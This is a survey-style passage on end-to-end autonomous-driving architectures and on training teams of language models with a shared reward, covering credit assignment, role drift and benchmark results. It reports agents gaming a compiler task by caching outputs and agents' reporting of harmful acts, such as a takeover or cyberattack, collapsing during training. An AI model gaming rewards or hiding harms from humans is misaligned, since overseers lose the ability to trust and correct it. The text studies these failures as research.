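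Naumann and colleagues attribute this partly to covariate shift, a difference between the situations a system trains on and those it encounters in use. Careful drivers rarely leave the center of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of returning to it, and a network that drifts has had little training in how to recover. Possible remedies include adding recovery examples and training the network while it drives in a simulator. The study used only imitation and trained its network without UniAD's intermediate labels, so the result shows a weakness of this form of training more than a limit on all end-to-end systems.

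In earlier work on nuPlan, a benchmark for planners, Dauner and colleagues reported a similar gap in 2023. A rule-based planner beat learned planners in closed-loop simulation, even though the learned planners were better at predicting a human driver's path. The planners worked from lists of objects rather than camera images, so the result concerns planning alone.

More recent systems have improved on UniAD's evaluation, though many of their tests are only partly closed-loop. *DriveTransformer* (Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports the best results at the time on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulation. Its modules exchange information in parallel at every layer and read the sensor features directly, so its results support the idea that modules don't need to run in a strict sequence. But PARA-Drive still lacks closed-loop evidence, and *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*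 (2026) therefore considers its effectiveness in realistic driving insufficiently validated.

In *MOJITO*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove the interface between perception and planning altogether. Image features, laser-scan features and the planned path all update one another in each of twelve layers. Cheng and colleagues argue that when a planner receives only a compressed summary of the scene, learning from paths alone gives perception too weak a signal, so other systems need object labels as well. MOJITO trains on recorded paths alone. (Its image and laser branches start from models with extensive pretraining, which probably supply much of what object labels would otherwise teach.)

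MOJITO scored 88.9 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 88.1 for DiffusionDrive, a strong earlier system. NAVSIM combines measures such as collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, so it is a much better test than path error. However, it simulates a four-second plan without feedback. Other vehicles don't react to the car, and the system doesn't respond to its own mistakes, so the test misses cases where its responses would make them worse. MOJITO's 0.8-point lead is therefore weak evidence that removing the interface would make a car drive better.

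### What the companies say they have built

Tesla, Waymo and Mobileye all use end-to-end learning in some form. Most public information about their designs comes from the companies trying to sell them.

Tesla presents its system as one network. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said in a talk that the company's earlier modular approach was easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes version 12 of Tesla's software, from 2024, as a single network that replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. The paper follows the company's account and doesn't test whether the new architecture caused the improvement in driving.

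Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a mixed design. One encoder combines camera, laser and radar data, and a vision-language model interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. The modules exchange learned vectors, and gradients pass through the whole system during training. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, which Waymo uses for simulation, feedback during training, and safety checks while the car drives. A separate onboard layer then verifies the learned model's proposed path.

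Waymo's engineers regard this as end-to-end training of a modular system. Understanding AI reports that Dragomir Anguelov, one of Waymo's research leaders, told an interviewer that the phrase describes a way of training, not an architecture. According to the article, the companies probably exaggerate their differences. It notes that Wayve, another firm that promotes a single network, includes a "safety expert sub-system" in its own diagram.

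Waymo claims to have driven more than 100 million autonomous miles, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Even if these figures are right, they measure the whole service, including its sensors, choice of operating areas and testing, so they don't show whether learned vectors work better than object lists.

Mobileye argues more explicitly for separate modules. In *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) divide a system's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains because the design can't represent everything relevant, as when an object list omits an important detail. Variance is the error from learning the peculiarities of a limited set of examples. A hand-designed interface adds some bias but reduces variance, so each module needs less data. They base this on their earlier result about sample complexity, which depends on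 strong assumptions about independence. A single network avoids the interface's bias but needs far more data to reduce variance.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz illustrate the problem with 1,000 rare situations, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours of driving. Together these cause one failure per million hours. Mobileye's target is one per ten million, so engineers would have to fix 900 of them. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day would encounter one such situation a day, and they estimate that the job would take about three years, even if every fix worked immediately. Their assumptions imply about 6.3 years, because the remaining situations appear less often as more are fixed. Once half are fixed, for example, one appears only every other day. They chose the numbers for illustration, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how rare failures are really distributed.

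Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also cite Waymo as proof that an engineered system can have a small enough bias for safe driving. Waymo later described a planner that receives learned vectors as well as structured outputs, which makes that example harder to use. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz accept that a single network can output an object list too. Tractors and other rare vehicles appear beside the road far more often than directly in front of the car, so labels for all visible vehicles can teach the network about tractors long before one blocks its path.

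Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes the company's solution as a combination of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms. The company's engineers develop perception, planning and actuation independently, use overlapping sensors and methods, and encode basic safety rules by hand. Like Waymo's post, *Compound AI* explains the design but does not compare it with an alternative.

Computing limits also affect these choices. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that research papers often underreport delays and memory use, and that a large planner can look impressive offline yet respond too slowly in a vehicle. Waymo first trains large models, then trains smaller ones to imitate them and run on board. Because the smaller model drives the vehicle, an object list from the large model isn't enough for a safety check.

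### Whether structured outputs constrain the plan

If someone deletes a parked van from the object list and changes nothing else, the planner in a classical stack receives no information about the van and may drive into it. In PARA-Drive, the path stays the same because the planner never receives the list, which only records what another module detected in the shared features.

UniAD falls between the two. Deleting the van's box changes nothing, because the motion module receives the query that produced the box, not the box itself. The occupancy forecast does partly constrain the path, so deleting the van from it removes the push that keeps the path away from the van.

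MIND-Stack shows that an output can constrain the plan and still be wrong about the world. Its pose estimate fully determines how the controller steers, but training rewarded the network for reducing the driving error, even if the pose became less accurate. The unaltered copy gives a more reliable position but has no influence on the steering, so an engineer needs the altered estimate to explain why the car turned.

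Outputs that the planner doesn't use, such as a list of detected objects, are still useful. Training on their labels improves the shared features, and the outputs help locate some faults. If the list includes a van and the car hits it anyway, the problem probably lies in how the planner used the features. But a correct list doesn't prove that the planner took the van into account, and a planner with access to learned vectors may avoid a van that the list omits.

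A separate check can make a reported list of objects constrain the planner by rejecting any path that would hit one of them. Waymo's validation layer appears to serve this purpose, but it is less useful if it fails in the same situations as the planner. Suppose the planner proposes a collision once in 10,000 situations, and the check misses one collision in 100. If their errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in a million situations. But if half of the planner's errors occur because the encoder missed the object, and the check uses a list from the same encoder, all of those errors get through and the rate rises to about one in 20,000. Waymo's encoder produces both the learned vectors and a list of objects, so the check needs another source of information to catch what the encoder misses.

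## Training several language models on one final reward

In a driving stack, gradients can carry a planning error back to the tracker. Language models in a team exchange text, which gradients can't pass through, so developers instead have the team attempt the same task several times and reinforce the attempts that ended well. The usual method is a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a policy gradient method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. GRPO was designed for a single model, and with a team it is harder to assign credit to each model and to compare attempts fairly.

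### One update for the whole team

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, used a plain version of the procedure:

1. Run the whole workflow eight times on the same problem. Each run is an episode.
2. Score only the final answer, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each episode's score and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the episode's advantage.
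4. Give that advantage to every role, but apply it only to the tokens that the role wrote itself.
5. Update the weights by a policy gradient, which favors tokens with a positive advantage.

If two of the eight episodes succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in the two successful episodes gets an advantage of +1.73, and every token in the other six gets −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the team learns nothing from the problem.

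A role can therefore earn credit for work it did badly. Suppose three voters answer a question independently, each is right half the time, and the majority answer wins. One voter's answer matters only when the other two split, which happens half the time. The team succeeds in 75% of the episodes in which that voter is right and in 25% of those in which it is wrong, a gap of 50 points. With nine voters the gap shrinks to 27 points, whereas grading the voter directly would give a gap of 100. Each voter can still learn from the team's reward, because right answers earn more on average, but it needs more attempts than it would with direct grading.

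In a three-voter system built from 1.7-billion-parameter models, Zeng and colleagues found that about 19% of the voters' wrong answers earned the full reward because the system as a whole still got the problem right.

### Comparing like with like

A group average is a good baseline when every attempt answers the same prompt. This is the case when one model answers one question, but a team's later prompts contain what its members wrote earlier. If a coder and a tester take turns, for example, the coder's second prompt includes its first draft and the tester's tests, which differ from run to run.

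Suppose the first draft passes 80% of the hidden tests in one run and 20% in another. The coder's revision lowers the first score to 70% and raises the second to 50%. Training compares each revised score with their average, 60%, so it reinforces the harmful revision and discourages the helpful one. Pooling scores from different roles can cause the same problem if the scores measure different things.

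Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger-MAS*, blame such comparisons for cases where ordinary GRPO left a team worse than before training. One team's score on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, fell from 17.6% to 10.3%. They describe the error as a bias, but by Williams's argument about baselines, an offset shared by every revision of one draft cancels out on average, so most of the harm probably comes from extra noise.

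Their method, AT-GRPO, compares two outputs only if the same role wrote them at the same turn from the same prompt. Complete runs sampled side by side can't provide such groups after the first turn, because their histories have already diverged. Each later output would be alone in its group, with an advantage of zero. AT-GRPO therefore branches at every turn:

1. The role whose turn it is writes four candidate outputs from the current prompt.
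2. A scorer rates all four, and the training code computes their advantages within this group.
3. The system carries out the highest-scoring candidate and keeps the other three only as training data.
4. The next role starts from the resulting state and writes its own four candidates.
5. When the episodes are over, each model trains on the groups from the roles it played.

With two roles and four turns, this method takes 32 outputs, the same number as four complete runs. But it needs a score for every candidate at every turn, so a reward that arrives only at the end is not enough. Because each candidate is judged by its immediate score, a message that becomes useful two turns later gets little credit. And since every turn continues from the best of four outputs, the models train on better histories than they will see in use.

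The table shows results for teams of two Qwen3 models, each with eight billion parameters and its own weights. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, Plan-Path involves finding a route across a grid, and the remaining tasks are programming and competition mathematics. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Single model, trained | Team, untrained | Team, ordinary GRPO | Team, AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
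| Sokoban | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 33.1 |
| CodeContests | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 57.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.6 |

AT-GRPO had its biggest advantage over ordinary GRPO on Sokoban and no advantage on Plan-Path. It improved the untrained team by half a point or less on CodeContests and OlympiadBench. The Sokoban result also depended on the model, since a team of 1.7-billion-parameter models reached only 11.5% after similar training.

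Part of the team's advantage over the single model on Sokoban and Plan-Path comes from being able to run code. One of the team's roles had this ability and learned to write standard search algorithms, while the single model had to choose its moves directly. Joint training still clearly mattered on Plan-Path, where Zhao and colleagues found that agents trained separately did far worse when they were put to work together.

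### Which roles to train

Training one role and freezing the rest can make credit easier to assign. AgentFlow (2025) has a planner, an executor, a verifier and a generator that writes the answer, but it trains only the planner. The planner acts over several turns, and each turn receives the same final reward.

Kimi K2.5 (2026) trains an orchestrator, which divides a task among up to a hundred sub-agents, and leaves the sub-agents frozen. Zeng and colleagues report that the developers did this to avoid ambiguous credit assignment and unstable training. A good plan can fail because a sub-agent makes a mistake, and training then discourages the plan. Frozen sub-agents still make such mistakes, but at a steady rate, so the orchestrator can learn how well each kind of plan works on average. If the sub-agents were changing too, what the orchestrator had learned might no longer apply. The drawback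 is that frozen sub-agents never improve, so the orchestrator has to work around their weaknesses.

MMOA-RAG (2025) trains all of a retrieval pipeline together except the retriever, which stays fixed. A rewriter turns the question into search queries, a selector picks from the retrieved passages, and a generator writes the answer. All three learn from the final answer's word overlap with a reference answer, so the selector, like the jointly trained retrievers, can learn without labelled passages. The baseline comes from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward, instead of from a group average.

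### One set of weights or several

A shared policy learns from every role's experience, but the roles may require conflicting changes to its weights. Zhao and colleagues argue that whether to share a policy should depend on how different the roles are. With the 1.7-billion-parameter models, separate policies scored 1.0 to 3.1 points higher on three programming benchmarks, where one role writes code and the other writes tests. On OlympiadBench, where both roles reason about mathematics, the shared policy scored 39.6% and separate policies scored 35.2%. But with the larger models, separate policies scored higher on AIME 2024 and the two arrangements tied on OlympiadBench, so overlap between the roles doesn't fully explain the results.

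Zeng and colleagues found a less obvious reason why shared policies lag. Their training code averages the loss over the tokens of each output and then over all the outputs. If a voter writes 3,000 tokens and the aggregator that combines the votes writes 300, each of the aggregator's tokens counts ten times as much. On mathematics, the role that decided the final answer contributed far more than its share of the gradient, and the roles that solved the problems learned slowly.

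To test this explanation, they gave more weight to the roles that write longer outputs. In the voting system, the shared policy then reached 90% of its expected gain by step 136 instead of step 281, compared with step 109 for separate policies. A developer who compares shared and separate policies without checking this weighting may mostly be measuring the effect of an averaging rule.

With separate policies, the problem was instead that the training code updated the voters' weights three times in each training step and the aggregator's only once. This happened because the three voters, which shared one set of weights, produced three times as much training data as the aggregator, and the code used batches of a fixed size. The voting system's accuracy with separate policies peaked at 50.9% at step 190, then fell to 40.7% by step 300. Combining the voters' three updates into one delayed the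 decline. The shared-policy version was at its best at step 300, with 46.5%, so whether separate policies look better than a shared one can depend on when training stops.

### Team rewards and local rewards

A local reward scores a role on its own job. In AT-GRPO, role i's reward at turn t is

r(t, i) = α × team reward + local reward for role i

with α set to 1. For the coder and the tester, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is its own code's pass rate. The tester's is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes, which penalizes tests that demand the wrong output.

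However, a test that every program passes would also earn the tester the full local reward. Only the team reward favors tests that expose bugs, and it does so indirectly, through the coder's next revision. Computing the local reward also requires a correct program for every training problem. MMOA-RAG requires less, adding only small penalties for obvious faults, such as too many sub-questions from the rewriter or too long an answer from the generator.

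Better credit assignment doesn't necessarily produce better roles. When Zeng and colleagues graded each voter on its own answer, the voters were still less accurate than a model trained alone. The team reward had widened this accuracy gap late in training but hadn't caused it. A trained predictor can also supply local rewards, as in *Optimas*, and these rewards may reduce role drift.

### Whether the team beats one well-trained model

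To find out when joint training helps, Zeng and colleagues trained 36 systems. These covered three workflows, three sizes of Qwen3 model, two subjects (mathematics and programming), and shared or separate policies. The workflows were:

- **Evaluator loop.** A generator answers, and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back with criticism. The generator gets up to three attempts in mathematics and two in programming.
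- **Voting.** Three generators answer independently, and an aggregator chooses among their answers or combines them.
- **Orchestrator and workers.** An orchestrator writes a plan, three workers each write a solution, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

All 36 beat their untrained versions. For example, voting with four-billion-parameter models and separate policies rose from 53.0% to 68.1% in mathematics. This gain could have come from the models working better together or from their becoming better at mathematics. To separate the two, the researchers trained a single model on the same problems, but not in the roles, and then put it into every role of the untrained workflow.

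The table shows how many percentage points each jointly trained team scored above or below its substitute. The column headings give the model size in billions of parameters, and differences below about two points count as ties.

| Workflow and policies | Math 0.6 | Math 1.7 | Math 4 | Code 0.6 | Code 1.7 | Code 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator loop, separate | +6.7 | +9.1 | +3.3 | +4.0 | +3.1 | −9.0 |
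| Evaluator loop, shared | −3.3 | +2.1 | −6.1 | +1.9 | −3.4 | −1.2 |
| Voting, separate | −3.6 | +0.7 | −2.8 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −3.6 |
| Voting, shared | −3.9 | −3.7 | −11.6 | −0.8 | −2.8 | −6.1 |
| Workers, separate | −1.6 | −3.0 | −8.1 | +1.6 | +0.1 | −6.4 |
| Workers, shared | −6.1 | −6.2 | −6.4 | +0.3 | −2.7 | −8.7 |

Joint training clearly beat the substitute only for the evaluator loop with separate policies, in five of six settings. The loop's 2.1-point lead with a shared policy was not statistically significant. Joint training of the other two workflows at best matched the substitute and often did much worse.

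One reason is that the roles doing the solving never became better solvers than a model trained alone. At their team's best checkpoint in mathematics, the 1.7-billion-parameter workers got 37% of problems right by themselves, compared with 50% for the single model. The team's structure had to make up the difference, but the roles in charge of the final answer had learned only simple rules that a few lines of code could carry out. The aggregator did about as well as counting the votes, and when the synthesizer gave only an answer, it returned the workers' most common one.

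An even simpler method, asking the single model three times and taking its most common answer, scored 5.9 to 8.4 points higher in mathematics than teams of jointly trained voters with separate policies.

The evaluator loop succeeded because its two roles learned to use the extra turns. In mathematics, each response was limited to 5,120 tokens, and many attempts hit that limit before reaching an answer. The evaluator learned to send these unfinished attempts back. The generator learned to finish on its first turn mainly when it was likely to be right, and otherwise to complete the work later. With the largest models, 60% of first attempts hit the limit and 40% were correct, but 75% of final answers were correct. A model trained alone never learned this strategy because it had no second turn.

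This looks less impressive once the single model gets more room as well:

| Accuracy in mathematics | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator loop, separate policies | 39.5 | 57.6 | 75.2 |
| Single model, one response | 31.4 | 49.9 | 66.6 |
| Single model, continuing if cut off | 33.3 | 55.9 | 73.3 |
| Single model, one response of up to 15,360 tokens | 34.6 | 56.4 | 76.3 |

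At the two larger sizes, raising the length limit on a single response eliminated most of the team's lead or reversed it, and the single response used only about half as many tokens as the team. At those sizes, the team had largely learned a way around the limit. With the smallest models, the team kept a lead of about five points, but its evaluator often stated the answer in its criticism, so it was doing part of the generator's job.

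At the two larger sizes, a fixed rule that sent back every unfinished attempt also worked about as well as the trained evaluator. The generator had learned the harder part of the strategy, but that part was useful only because the generator would get another turn.

Zeng and colleagues ran each setting once and chose the best checkpoint on the same problems they used for the final score, so small differences mean little. Their models were small, and the tasks involved no tools. The lack of tools may explain much of the contrast with AT-GRPO's results on Plan-Path, where one role had to run code and the other had to check and use the output. Joint training seems to help most when roles must respond to each other over several turns. Using a single trained model in the same workflow is still an easy first thing to try.

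### One reward for an organization of nine

*Avalon-M1* applies a team reward at a much larger scale. The company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model, with 12 billion parameters active per token, to act as a small firm. One copy is the CEO and can hire up to eight specialists. All the copies use the same weights and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read. They share files, post to a message board, and can read the full record of any other copy's reasoning and actions.

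The system makes a group of 16 attempts at each task. It adds up all the agents' rewards in each attempt and compares the total with the group average. Every token written by any agent in that attempt then gets the same advantage, which makes it unclear which agent deserves credit. Kimi K2.5's developers froze their sub-agents to avoid this ambiguity. In this system, large batches helped average out the noise. They started at 200 groups and grew to as many as 900.

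Besides rewarding collective success, training penalized failed tool calls and teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed. A time limit added to the pressure to work in parallel, since a team could earn more than a lone agent if it got further before time ran out. The limit rose from two hours to just over five during training.

After 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set had risen from 46.3% to 51.8%. That average covers four hiring budgets, including a budget of zero, so it doesn't measure the benefit of having a team. Comparing the trained model working alone with the same model given eight hires is a better test of that benefit. The team scored higher on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and averaged 3.6 points higher across all 16. On a set of olympiad proofs, the team scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for the model alone. The team did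 worse on some programming benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it scored 41.6%, compared with 48.3% for the model alone.

A team also writes much more text than a lone agent. As a control, the researchers refused to accept the lone agent's answer until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire team. On the benchmarks where the team had been ahead, this recovered about four fifths of the combined gain. On the olympiad proofs, the lone agent scored 38.8%, which recovered nearly all of the gain. Eight independent agents, with a selector that picked one of their answers, also came within a point of the team on average.

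The team's clearer advantage was speed. It reached similar scores in about a third of the time the lone agent needed to write the same number of tokens. The researchers did not measure these times directly but calculated them from fixed processing speeds and the order in which agents depended on one another. *Avalon-M1* does not compare the team with a single agent trained on the same tasks with the same amount of computation, which was the comparison that mattered most in the study of 36 systems. It shows that one undivided reward can train a useful team, but not that training a team was better than training one agent.

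### What the organization learned

The teams developed an internal structure that the reward did not specify. In environments where teams built software, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%. Other specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as they read another colleague's. The lead did more building than managing, and used only 6.5% of its tool calls for coordination, compared with 31% for the rest of the team.

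Plans also changed during training. Early on, 71% of opening plans divided the software into components and gave each to a different agent. By the end, 36% did so, and 49% had one main builder with others testing and reviewing. The share of attempts with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%. Scores improved alongside these changes, but the experiments don't show that the changes caused the improvement. The researchers had also supplied the CEO role, and the model had learned from human writing full of descriptions of companies and lead engineers.

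Inspecting the interface between these agents requires looking at more than their messages, because a specialist that reads the lead's private reasoning may depend on details that no agent posted. That reasoning also became more clipped during training, possibly because of the deadline, and no reward required it to stay readable to people.

Some teams earned the reward without doing the intended work. In one environment, teams had to write a C compiler, and an existing compiler was available for a later stage of the build. One agent ran that compiler on the practice programs and stored the outputs in a table. Its submission scored 1,247, while the best honest one scored 289. The researchers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code to close this and other loopholes. With a flat team reward, an exploit like this reinforces every agent in the attempt, including those that took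 no part in it.

### Refusing harm and reporting it

Learning from a common reward did not always make the model more cooperative. In a game where eight players could hunt a stag together or settle for a smaller guaranteed payoff, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training. Agents increasingly explained choosing the smaller payoff by the risk that others wouldn't join, while openly selfish reasoning did not increase. In another game, contributions to a common pot stayed at 94% to 97% throughout training when players could punish one another, but fell well below their peak when they could not.

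The researchers also tested ten checkpoints in three scenarios that gave agents a chance to do something harmful and a chance to tell a human about it. They ran each scenario 30 times per checkpoint.

| Scenario | Harmful act | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a human committee | No agent did it | All runs | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
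| Signing a doctored safety report | At least 99% of engineers refused | 68% of engineers | 36–38% at steps 165–170, then 53% at step 200 |
| Joining other agents in a cyberattack | No agent joined | 77% of runs | 0–3% of runs from step 150 |

Refusals held almost perfectly, so an assessor who tested only whether agents refused would have seen almost no change. But reporting collapsed in the takeover and cyberattack scenarios and did not recover. In the safety-report scenario, reporting fell and then recovered, and the difference between step 50 and step 200 could be chance. The agents still recognized the problem for most of training. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the humans in 97% or more of runs up to step 180, though this dropped to 70% at step 200.

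The researchers suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the team. But they had no comparison model trained as a single agent, so they can't tell whether the decline came from the shared reward, from reinforcement learning in general, or from something specific to these tasks. They plan to test their explanation by rewarding reports to outsiders during training.

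## Checking whether each module still does its assigned job

A system's final score depends only on its final output, so it can't show what each module contributed. Suppose a retrieval system answers 100 yes/no questions. The retrieved passage and the generator's own memory give the same answer for 90 of them, and each source is right on five of the other ten. A generator that relies entirely on the passages and one that never reads them get the same score, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

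If the generator's memory is right on six of the ten questions where it disagrees with the passages, an outcome reward favors ignoring the passages, even if the designers told the generator to use them. The generator can then start to drift from its assigned role while the system's score rises.

### Four checks

To find out what a module is doing, engineers can change its inputs or examine its outputs.

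| Check | Sign of drift | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the evidence with evidence for a different answer | The answer stays the same | The module may be right to distrust a false passage |
| Remove an input, or hide one module's message from the next | The later output barely changes | A large change shows influence, which may be harmful |
| Search a module's output for work that belongs to another | Such work becomes more common during training | A name or phrase can appear for innocent reasons |
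| Score the module on its own task | Its score falls while the system's rises | The module's metric may reward the wrong things |

All four need a baseline measured before joint training. Modules can also leave their roles without joint training. In *ATC*, Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026) call this "role drift" in teams of prompted models, where a verifier, for example, starts planning.

### A reader that stopped following its passages

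Cao and colleagues tested for role drift in two systems. The first answers yes/no questions from HotpotQA. One language model writes a search query, a frozen keyword-matching retriever finds a Wikipedia passage, and a second language model, the reader, answers from it. Both language models are versions of the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with separate trainable weights. After some supervised training, the researchers trained the models further with REINFORCE for ten epochs (passes through the training data), rewarding only the final answer. They tested on 176 questions and averaged the results over three random seeds.

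One test of the reader replaced its passages with ones that implied the opposite answer. For the question of whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state, the original passages place both in California, but the altered ones place Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that follows its evidence should switch from yes to no. A reader that ignored the passages would give the answer implied by the altered passages 50.6% of the time.

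Before reinforcement learning, the reader matched it 86% of the time. This fell to 54% according to the paper's text, or to 58.9% at epoch 9 according to its table. The table's figure is better to use because it has a stated epoch and is averaged over the three seeds. A separate set of runs, also trained on the final answer alone, ended at about 75%, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Over the same period, the system's accuracy rose.

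Rewarding correct answers encouraged the reader to drift toward answering from memory, because a keyword search sometimes returns the wrong passage and memory is then more reliable. The reader was also instructed to report when the passages didn't support an answer, but doing so earned no reward, whereas guessing yes or no would be right about half the time.

In another check, Cao and colleagues gave the drifted reader unrelated passages. It still answered 18.7% of questions correctly, compared with 3.0% for a reader trained with a remedy to keep it in its role. They conclude that the drifted reader answered from memory regardless of the passage. That seems slightly too strong, since its accuracy with the normal passages was 44.7%. Its answers evidently still depended on whether the passage was relevant. It may have used the passage to decide whether to answer, then taken the answer from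 memory.

### A decomposer that did the solver's work

The second system answers MuSiQue questions, which require several facts in sequence. A decomposer with seven billion parameters reads the question and some passages, then writes two to four sub-questions. Later sub-questions are supposed to refer to earlier answers by number, as in "What is the population of #1?" A solver with half a billion parameters answers the sub-questions in order. Training again used REINFORCE for ten epochs with three seeds, and the test set had 200 questions.

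Accuracy rose from about 24% to 55%, while the share of sub-questions that contained an answer the solver was supposed to find rose from 14% to 60%. Most of the increase in that share came after epoch 4, when it tripled in a single epoch, so an engineer who checked the decomposer only at epoch 4 would have found little wrong.

One test question asks which other county borders the county where Imperial is located. The decomposer first asked where Imperial, Texas, is, but its next two sub-questions already named Pecos County. Pecos County is only an intermediate answer, so the 60% includes cases in which the decomposer did only part of the solver's work. The decomposer took these answers from the passages. When Cao and colleagues removed the passages, the system's accuracy fell to 5%.

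The decomposer has an incentive to answer sub-questions itself because the solver is weak. Suppose the solver answers an abstract sub-question correctly 40% of the time, and a question requires two of them. If its errors are independent, the system is right 16% of the time. If the decomposer fills in the correct first answer, this rises to 40%. If it also writes the final answer into the second sub-question, the solver only has to copy it.

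Cao and colleagues deliberately chose a weak solver, both to imitate systems in which a capable model plans and a cheap one carries out the steps, and to increase the pressure to drift. Their experiment therefore shows how drift can happen more than how large it usually is. When they held the decomposer to its role, most of the accuracy gain disappeared. Drift doesn't require such an unequal pair of models, though. In Zeng and colleagues' study, the smallest evaluator often gave away the answer to a generator of its own size.

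### An agent that stopped contributing

A module can also drift from its assigned job by doing almost nothing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, a system in which a planning agent guides a reasoning agent through mathematics problems. The agents share one set of weights and learn from the same final reward. After training, the reasoning agent often returned a blank message or summarized what the planner had written.

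The researchers measured each agent's influence by preventing the model from attending to one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Despite these shifts, the score on MATH500 fell only from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after, a difference of three of the 500 problems.

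Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to dividing the loss by the number of turns, which gives each turn in a successful two-turn run twice the weight of a turn in an equally successful four-turn run. Runs with blank or trivial messages tend to be shorter, so training favors them. They claim that the division also favors short runs that fail, but dividing by fewer turns should make the penalty larger, so the explanation seems to work only for successful runs. Removing the division reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

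### Whether an outcome reward teaches good search

Search agents are a useful test case because engineers can score the search separately from the answer. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained Search-R1-style agents by rewarding only exact-match answers, then examined their searches on seven question sets. They counted a run as flawed if the agent never searched, repeated a query, or issued an invalid query, such as a blank one.

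With a three-billion-parameter model, 23.4% of runs were flawed. The retrieved text contained the right answer in 43% of the flawed runs and 64% of the others, though some of this gap may arise because agents search badly on harder questions. However, two thirds of the runs that failed to find the answer had none of these flaws. Their queries were well formed but unhelpful, so counting obvious mistakes would miss most of the failures.

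Wang and colleagues then split training into two stages. The first rewarded the agent only for retrieving text that contained the answer, and the second rewarded only the final answer. In the table, recall is the share of runs in which the retrieved text contained the answer.

| Training | Flawed runs | Recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| Search stage only | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
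| Search stage, then final answer | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

The agent didn't learn to search well when the outcome reward was its only training signal, but using that reward in the second stage halved the share of flawed runs and slightly raised recall. This suggests that an outcome reward can refine search skills the agent already has, much as reinforcement learning on parity worked once the model sometimes used the right method. The study doesn't show role drift in the strict sense, because it compares training methods and doesn't establish that the outcome reward made search worse than before.

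Training a module only to improve its score on its own task can also make the whole system worse. When the first stage continued beyond about 50 steps, recall kept improving but answer accuracy collapsed. Adding a penalty for flawed searches made them even less common during that stage, but recall grew more slowly and the final answers were worse.

An agent may find good evidence and still not use it. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that agents trained only on outcomes learned to retrieve evidence and then guess from memory. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that such agents often reasoned unfaithfully even when their answers were right. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes shortcuts and hallucinations that outcome rewards don't detect in agents built for longer research tasks.

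But rewarding the intermediate steps is not always better. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared step rewards with outcome rewards on three base models. The simplest outcome reward performed as well as step rewards or better in most settings, and step rewards could over-correct the agent's behavior. These results are a reason to check intermediate work even when engineers don't train on it.

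### Translators that stopped using English

Researchers saw language models drift from their assigned roles well before the current generation of agents. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, connected a French-to-English translator to an English-to-German one, each already trained separately on translated talks. They then trained the pair to translate image captions from French to German, without checking the English in between. The first translator learned by REINFORCE, with a reward that depended on the probability the second assigned to the correct German sentence. The second learned directly from the German sentences.

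They chose translation because it let them score every step. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation. Higher scores are better.

| What trained on the captions | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second translator only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both | 12.4 | 24.5 |

Joint training raised the German score by 8.2 points but lowered the English score by nearly 15. About three quarters of the German improvement was available without changing the first translator, so changing it added only about two points.

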